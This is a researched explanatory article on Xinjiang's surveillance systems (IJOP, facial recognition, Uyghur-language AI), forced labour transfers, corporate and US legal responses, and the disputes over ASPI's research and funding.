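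Officials made the decisions about detention, but they had little reason to be lenient, because the app scored their performance and the crackdown also targeted officials who seemed disloyal. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), ASPI's most recent major study of the subject, reports that early versions of IJOP wrongly classified some people as high risk, and that police nevertheless had orders to follow the system without question.

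### One week in June 2017

The China Cables, leaked Chinese government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in November 2019, show the results of these flags. One document, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), reports that IJOP flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017.

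| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put under preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

"Education and training" meant the camps, so officials sent about 22 people to a camp for each one the police held on suspicion of a crime. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that the authorities judged almost everyone flagged to be fit for detention or internment. The figures support this, since 90% were either locked up or listed as people officials could not yet detain. There is no category for people whom officials had investigated and cleared. In Kashgar, the prefecture with the most flags, the camp, surveillance and "unable to be detained" figures add up to exactly the 16,354 people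 flagged, so none of them could have been cleared.

The bulletin also shows that the data was unreliable. Officials had trouble with people who had moved away, phones registered under false names, and dead people whose documents someone else was using. The prefectures' flags also add up to 200 more than the stated total. The Party committee responded by ordering household visits and the use of "ten household joint defence", a scheme that groups households to keep watch on one another. Officials were to base a person's punishment on the number and seriousness of their tags. Public employees were treated more gently. If checks found no problem, they could settle the matter with their employer and sign a guarantee.

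These figures cover one week near the start of the mass internments, so they cannot be multiplied into an annual total. China's government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019). ICIJ had linguists and other experts examine the documents. One of these experts, James Mulvenon, who specialises in authenticating classified Chinese documents, found that they matched the official templates completely.

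### Matching faces and guessing ethnicity

Facial recognition can identify people who carry neither a phone nor an identity card. The software finds a face in the camera image, and a neural network converts it into a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. At a checkpoint, the computer may compare the face only with the photograph on the person's identity card. To search a watch list, it compares the face with every face on the list and raises an alarm if the similarity passes a set threshold.

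Searching a watch list produces many more mistakes. Suppose a camera films 10,000 people a day and the list has 10,000 names. The system then makes 100 million comparisons, and even if only one in a million is a false match, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day. With a stricter threshold, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more of the people the police want.

Guessing ethnicity is a different task from identifying a person. Developers train a classifier on photographs labelled by ethnic group, and it then estimates how likely a new face is to belong to each group. It can therefore single out any Uyghur who walks past, including people the police haven't already named on a watch list, as well as any Kazakh or Han person it misclassifies as Uyghur.

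The main evidence that Chinese companies tested such a tool came from IPVM, a US publication on the video surveillance industry. In December 2020 it reported finding a January 2018 test document on the website of Huawei, the telecommunications company. Huawei had tested facial recognition software from Megvii, a Beijing AI company, on its own video equipment. The functions that passed included a "Uyghur alert" and estimates of age, sex and ethnicity. Huawei acknowledged the document but said this was only a test with no real-world use. Megvii said it did not design its systems to target or label ethnic groups.

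The replies don't explain why anyone would test an alert without a customer in mind. Still, the document proves only that the function existed and worked in a test. The *New York Times* provided better evidence of use in April 2019, when it reported that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had checked whether people were Uyghurs 500,000 times in a month. Sanmenxia is well over 1,000 kilometres from Xinjiang, so Uyghurs who took factory jobs in other provinces could be subject to the same technology there. ASPI did not discover the document or the police checks itself.

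### Companies, neighbourhood committees and police

ASPI's own work on the companies began with an online map of Chinese technology firms, launched in April 2019. That November, Danielle Cave, Fergus Ryan and Vicky Xu added 11 companies and organisations, many of them in AI and surveillance, bringing the total to 23. The additions included the facial recognition developers Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu and CloudWalk, and the camera maker Dahua. The map covers the companies' overseas projects, research partnerships and dealings with the Chinese state.

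In June 2019, a Huawei executive told a British parliamentary committee that the company's contracts in Xinjiang were with third parties. ASPI found official announcements and Huawei's own publicity that described direct work with the Xinjiang police. Such sources are strong evidence of a business relationship, since neither side had a reason to invent one, but they give little information about how the police used the equipment. Contracts can also link a company to a particular system. Human Rights Watch notes, for example, that the camera maker Hikvision, a CETC subsidiary, won a 2017 contract to supply equipment for IJOP.

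In October 2021, ASPI's Xinjiang Data Project published *The architecture of repression*, by Xu, James Leibold and Daria Impiombato, which focused on the government rather than suppliers. The report used thousands of Chinese-language sources, including leaked police records and unpublished budget papers, and mapped 170 government bureaus, according to Axios' *Mapping repression in China's Xinjiang region* (2021). The aim was to identify the offices and officials that carried out the policies so that foreign governments could hold them to account.

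One of the most important of these bodies was the political and legal affairs commission, the Party organ that oversees the police and courts. In most of China it only coordinates other agencies, but in Xinjiang it set off millions of local investigations, as The Strategist explains in its summary of the project. Between July 2016 and June 2017 it flagged 1,869,310 people for using Zapya, a file-sharing app, a figure ICIJ had already published with the China Cables. That is equivalent to about one in seven of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims. It is also well above most estimates of the number held in the camps at any one time, so officials still had to choose which of the people flagged to detain.

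Neighbourhood committees, the lowest level of city administration, did much of this work. Al Jazeera's *Xinjiang’s ‘architecture of repression’ targets Muslim Uighurs* describes how committees and police in Urumqi monitored residents with the help of "micro clues", small irregularities that the system picks out. ASPI's researchers used the leaked files to trace the case of Anayit Abliz, an 18-year-old whom the authorities caught using a file-sharing app and later sentenced to three years. While he was in detention, committee officials visited his family six times in one week to check on their behaviour and mood.

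Xinjiang's system relied on so much human labour that it is misleading to describe it as control by AI. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials and staff of state enterprises to visit and monitor residents, and some later stayed in Uyghur homes. One official complained that colleagues' eyes were red with tiredness from keeping up with the work IJOP generated. The authorities used AI in the narrower sense to recognise faces and number plates. The rules that Human Rights Watch found in the app could run on an ordinary database, although the organisation could not tell whether the central system used more advanced methods. Without facial recognition the police would still have had checkpoints, identity cards, phone searches and informers, but they could hardly have combined records on millions of people and sent officials thousands of names a week without computers.

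### Uyghur-language AI and satellites

The most visible police measures have eased since Ma Xingrui replaced Chen Quanguo as Xinjiang's Party secretary in December 2021, and there is little recent evidence from inside the region. *The party's AI*, published in December 2025, deliberately leaves aside the older camera networks and IJOP to look for newer systems. Much of it covers censorship and the courts across China. Ryan had a similar emphasis in a March 2026 CIVICUS interview, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*.

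The closest link to policing is Shanghai's 206 System, a case-handling system that advises prosecutors and judges on whether to arrest a suspect. Its developer, iFlytek, is a voice-recognition company that was also among the 83 brands in *Uyghurs for sale*. Two academics with inside access found that the system weighs more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors tell defendants its recommendation but not how it works. Ryan and colleagues warn that software trained on past cases could build in discrimination against Uyghurs. Their fear is reasonable, because a US system for predicting reoffending showed serious racial disparities, but they present no figures on how the 206 System treats different ethnic groups. They also caution that officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, so some of the capabilities described may be little more than marketing.

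ASPI's claims about satellites should be read with similar caution. In 2018 a Chinese university and the company Guoxing Aerospace developed the Xinjiang Jiaotong-01, a satellite that analyses images on board. Its developers said its uses included security, farming, tourism and environmental protection, and a year later Guoxing helped build a traffic-monitoring system based on it. Ryan and colleagues write that its 15 or so orbits a day allow "systematic continuous regional surveillance". However, most of those orbits pass nowhere near Xinjiang, so a single satellite can map roads and construction but cannot follow a person or a car through the day.

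The evidence on language is stronger because it comes from the developers themselves. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The laboratory's website describes plans for a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would analyse text, pictures and video, track topics and sentiment, and issue early warnings. The laboratory also wants to monitor speakers of these languages abroad, in countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey.

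The state is paying for this work because companies have little reason to. China has about 12 million Uyghurs in a population of 1.4 billion. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and other commercial Chinese models handle minority languages poorly. DeepSeek still launched a government service platform that is supposed to understand Uyghur, in 2025, for Khorgos, a city on Xinjiang's border with Kazakhstan. The laboratory's plans don't prove that it has a working system, and Chinese internet companies were still advertising for human censors who could read Uyghur and Tibetan.

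## What companies and governments did, and how China attacked the research

ASPI contacted all 83 brands before it published the labour report and offered to deal with late replies online. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a charity that asks companies to answer human rights allegations, then made its own requests. According to its *China* (2020), 15 companies eventually replied, but Apple, Esprit and Fila did not.

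Abercrombie & Fitch told ASPI that it had instructed its vendors to end their relationships with the suppliers concerned in 2020. It and Adidas had both recently stopped using Huafu, a yarn maker in Anhui that had taken workers from Hotan. H&M said in September 2020 that it had never worked with Huafu's Anhui mill. It also said that it had found no sign of forced labour at another Huafu mill, but would phase out its indirect business with that mill within a year. These are the clearest effects of ASPI's work on business, because the companies were responding to a report that named them.

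Adidas, Bosch and Panasonic replied that they had no direct contracts with the suppliers involved. That may well be true, but many of the links ASPI found run through a supplier's supplier, and Xu and colleagues noted that no brand could rule out a connection further down the chain. L Brands, then the parent company of Victoria's Secret, said its suppliers complied with forced labour laws.

Nike and Apple said they had investigated. Nike said Taekwang had stopped hiring people from Xinjiang in 2019 and an outside audit had since found none left at the Qingdao plant. This fits ASPI's figure of about 600 workers there in January 2020 if they left soon afterwards, but it doesn't show whether they left freely. Xu and colleagues had warned companies against a "knee-jerk rejection" of Uyghur labour, because factories might send workers back to Xinjiang against their will. They wanted brands to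 use their leverage over a factory first and stop using it only if that failed.

### What happened to O-Film

Apple responded to the allegations in July 2020, just after the US Commerce Department added O-Film's Nanchang company to its Entity List, which restricts the sale of US goods and technology to listed organisations. Apple had sent outside investigators to O-Film in March and followed up with surprise audits in June and July, according to MacDailyNews' *Investigators find no evidence of any forced labor at Apple suppliers* (2020). The auditors checked employees' documents and interviewed workers in local languages. Apple concluded that there was "no evidence of any forced labour on Apple production lines" (MacRumors, 2020).

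Apple's finding and ASPI's could both be correct. Apple's covers only its own lines, and O-Film had many other customers. The 700 Uyghurs ASPI traced had arrived in Nanchang three years earlier, and if they had contracts of a year or two, they would have gone home before the investigators came.

The listing restricts only what O-Film can get from the United States, so it did not forbid Apple to buy from the company. For a time O-Film denied reports that Apple had dropped it and said its orders were stable, according to Yicai Global's *Ofilm Sinks Despite Denying Reports Apple Dropped It From Supply Chain*. In March 2021 it disclosed that an overseas customer was cutting ties. That customer, widely understood to be Apple, had provided 22.51% of O-Film's operating income in 2019, Reuters reported. O-Film's shares fell by the daily limit of 10%, and the company had by then lost more than half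 its value since the listing, according to Tang (2021) in *China's Ofilm Hits Limit Down After Confirming Apple Contract Loss*.

Accounts differ on why Apple dropped O-Film. An unnamed source in BusinessLIVE's *Apple said to have cut ties with Chinese parts supplier Ofilm* (2021) said Apple had acted over the labour transfer allegations. Caixin's *Apple Said to Cancel Orders With Mobile-Camera Maker as U.S. Sanctions Bite* (2021) attributed the loss to the US sanctions, and O-Film's founder, Cai Rongjun, blamed changes in the international trade environment. These explanations overlap because the United States had listed O-Film over forced labour. Most likely the allegations led to the listing, which made O-Film a risky supplier. The evidence that Apple acted on labour grounds comes from one anonymous source.

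### Why factory audits could not settle it

An auditor at a factory in eastern China can check wages, hours and identity papers, and find out whether any workers come from Xinjiang. The auditor will find it much harder to establish whether those workers could have refused the job, because that means asking them, and they may have a government minder at the factory and relatives at home whom officials visit.

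Suppose that 99% of willing workers would tell an auditor they came by choice, and that 95% of coerced workers would say the same out of fear. If the auditor initially thinks coercion and consent are equally likely, hearing "I chose this job" should raise the probability of consent only from 50% to 51%. Hearing "they made me come" would be much stronger evidence, but under these assumptions only one coerced worker in twenty would say it.

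US lawmakers made a similar argument about audits in Xinjiang itself. The first version of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* (2020), called them unreliable because workers could not speak freely, forced and voluntary workers were mixed together, and officials had reasons to hide coercion. That September, several auditing firms said they would no longer inspect factories in Xinjiang. Auditors could still enter factories in the eastern provinces, as Apple's did. ASPI had itself recommended "robust and independent" audits, and they remain useful for finding transferred workers and recording their living conditions, but a clean audit is very weak evidence that workers consented.

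### The US lists and ASPI's appendix

On 20 July 2020 the US Commerce Department added eleven Chinese companies to the Entity List, nine of them for forced labour and two for genetic analysis used in the repression of Muslim minorities. Its announcement, *Commerce Department Adds Eleven Chinese Entities Implicated in Human Rights Abuses*, names the companies but gives no evidence for individual cases. Seven of the nine companies listed for forced labour appear in the appendix to *Uyghurs for sale*.

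| Company listed for forced labour | Workers recorded in ASPI's appendix |
|---|---|
| Nanchang O-Film Tech | 700 in 2017 |
| Tanyuan Technology | 236 in March 2019 |
| Nanjing Synergy Textiles | 46, reported in early 2019 |
| KTK Group | 41 in July 2019 |
| Hefei Bitland | Part of a group of 1,554 in 2018 |
| Hefei Meiling | Part of the same group of 1,554 |
| Changji Esquel Textile | 34 over two years, inside Xinjiang |
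| Hetian Haolin Hair Accessories | Not in the appendix |
| Hetian Taida Apparel | Not in the appendix |

The two companies missing from ASPI's table are both in Hotan, and US customs had already blocked goods from each of them. All six of the listed companies outside Xinjiang are in the table. ASPI's research very probably supplied names for this list. Commerce could have found them in the same Chinese notices that ASPI used, but a separate search is unlikely to have picked out a textile mill with 46 transferred workers and found no eastern factory that ASPI had missed. Commerce did leave out Taekwang, the best documented case.

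ASPI cannot take the same credit for action against the surveillance companies. The United States listed Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu and iFlytek in October 2019, along with two other companies and 20 police and government bodies. This was five months before the labour report and a month before ASPI added several of these companies to its technology map.

### Reversing the burden of proof

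US law has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, but customs officers needed grounds to suspect particular goods before they could stop them. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA), which took effect in June 2022, reverses this for anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang or by a company on a government list. Officers presume that forced labour was involved and refuse entry. Under the text in the Congressional Record's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* (2021), an importer who wants an exception must do three things:

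1. Follow the government's guidance on tracing and managing supply chains.
2. Answer every question from customs completely.
3. Prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that no forced labour went into the goods.

That standard is higher than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases. Customs must also publish a report on each exception within 30 days. Since audits in Xinjiang can't establish that workers consented, hardly any importer could meet the third condition for goods made there, so the presumption works much like a ban. It is more practical for importers to show that the law does not apply, for instance by tracing a shirt's cotton to a farm outside Xinjiang.

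The 27 factories ASPI identified were outside Xinjiang, so the presumption covers them only if they use material from the region or are on a list the final act requires of entities that work with Xinjiang's government to transfer or receive workers from the region. The first list, in June 2022, had 20 names, including KTK, Hefei Bitland and Hefei Meiling. By January 2025 it had 144. US customs has also set up laboratories that use chemical traces to tell where materials such as cotton came from, but these tests cannot show whether a Uyghur working in Shandong was forced to sew a shirt.

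ASPI's influence on the law itself is harder to find. The 2020 bill's findings, the final act and the December 2021 House debate do not mention the institute. The bill's sponsor, James McGovern, traced it to work by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a body that advises Congress and the president. The commission held a hearing on forced labour in autumn 2019 and published its own report on 11 March 2020, ten days after ASPI's. The bill followed that month. The commission's report found it "increasingly impossible to conduct due diligence" in Xinjiang, according to Radio Free Asia (2020).

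ASPI's report came too late to start this process, but it gave supporters a number and a list of famous brands. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Do More to Tackle Forced Labor in Xinjiang* relied on both. *CPA Praises House Passage of Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, from an industry lobby called the Coalition for a Prosperous America, wrongly credited ASPI with finding that more than a million people had gone into the camps. Xu and colleagues had taken that figure from other researchers as background. Among government agencies, the State Department cited ASPI openly when it used the institute's count of detention sites.

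The House passed an earlier version of the act by 428 votes to 1, and a majority that large probably did not depend on any single report. The presumption expires in December 2029, or earlier if the president certifies that China has ended mass internment, forced labour and other gross abuses in Xinjiang.

Other governments have not gone as far as the United States. Australia's Modern Slavery Act of 2018 requires large companies to report on the risk of forced labour but does not ban imports. The Australian Senate passed a bill to ban imports made with forced labour in August 2021, but it never became law. The European Union adopted a ban in 2024 that applies from December 2027. It covers forced labour anywhere in the world, but the authorities must prove that forced labour was used, so importers of Xinjiang cotton will face a much lower hurdle in the EU than in the United States.

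### The campaign against ASPI

Chinese officials disputed some of ASPI's findings, including individual sites on its map, and also attacked the institute and its staff. In September 2020 the Global Times reported that China had barred Alex Joske, an ASPI analyst who studied the Communist Party's influence abroad. In November the Chinese embassy in Canberra gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances. One was that Australia funded an "anti-China think tank" that spread lies about Xinjiang. The embassy did not name ASPI, but no other Australian institute fits the description as well. The other grievances included Australia's ban on Huawei equipment in its 5G network and its call for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19.

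The attacks became personal in 2021. In late March, the Communist Youth League and state media recirculated H&M's statement from the previous year, and Chinese online shops removed H&M's products. Nationalist accounts then turned on Vicky Xu, the lead author of the labour report, who grew up in China. They called her a traitor, and some spread sexual images that they falsely claimed showed her. Other women of Chinese descent who reported on China from abroad suffered similar abuse. Such abuse does not test the research, but it makes publishing harder, especially for researchers with family in China.

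ASPI also analysed two networks of Twitter accounts that spread videos and messages denying abuses in Xinjiang. Twitter had linked both networks to the Chinese state and removed them, and it released their data in December 2021. One had just over 2,000 accounts and about 31,000 tweets. The other had only 112 accounts but about 36,000 tweets, and Twitter connected it to Changyu Culture, a company backed by the Xinjiang government.

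Twitter made the attribution itself, which matters because ASPI was a target of such campaigns and had an interest in exposing them. But the data includes only accounts that Twitter had caught, so it cannot show the size of the whole effort. It also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Most accounts in the larger network had hardly any followers, which suggests that the network reached few people unless diplomats or state media repeated its material.

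### Who paid for the research

China's main argument against ASPI is about its funding. In March 2025 Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said the institute had no credibility because it had long taken money from the US Department of Defense, diplomatic agencies and arms manufacturers (China Daily, 2025). ASPI has taken such funding. The British Foreign Office gave ASPI £10,000 that went towards the labour report, as Xu and colleagues disclosed in their acknowledgements. A US State Department grant supported the Xinjiang Data Project. The institute's sponsors have included Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Thales, although most of its money comes from the Australian government.

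China Daily cited Wall Street Journal figures that put US government grants at roughly 10 to 12% of ASPI's funding, but at about 70% of the funding for its China research since 2019. The second percentage is the relevant one here because the United States is China's main rival, and a research programme that gets most of its money from the US government has a reason to keep choosing subjects that interest Washington.

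Some Australians who do not speak for Beijing have made related criticisms. Bob Carr, a former foreign minister, accused ASPI of promoting a one-sided, pro-American worldview, and Geoff Raby, a former ambassador to China, called it the architect of the "China threat theory" in Australia. Capital Brief's *Think tank funding fight* looked at Australian think tanks generally and found it very difficult to tell where some got their money. ASPI replies that it publishes the names of its sponsors and that they have no say over its conclusions.

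ASPI's funding better explains its choice of subjects than its findings. A sponsor who wanted evidence against China could pay for a search of Chinese labour notices, but could not make Hotan's government announce that it had sent 700 people to Nanchang. Funding is more likely to have influenced matters of judgement, such as the title *Uyghurs for sale* or the decision to count every brand that a factory claimed as a customer. China Daily argued that choosing topics such as forced labour showed that ASPI had decided its conclusions in advance, but the same reasoning would apply to any study of an alleged abuse.

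ASPI's dependence on US money became a problem in early 2025, when the Trump administration froze foreign aid. ASPI suspended some of its China research after the State Department paused its grants, according to Capital Brief's *ASPI suspends China research as Trump's foreign aid cuts bite*. The projects were worth about US$1.2 million. Saving Seafood (2025), a fishing industry news site, attributed the lost money to the aid agency USAID, but the State Department is more likely to be the source because it had funded ASPI's earlier China work. Wong (2025) found that the freeze was forcing other nonprofits to suspend or stop research on subjects from human rights abuses to China's economy.

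ASPI continued to study China after the freeze, publishing its report on Chinese AI and surveillance ten months later, in December 2025. It corrected its Xinjiang map in 2021, but it is unclear whether anyone still updates the map. The Xinjiang Victims Database, rather than ASPI, carried out the 2025 survey of the region's jails.
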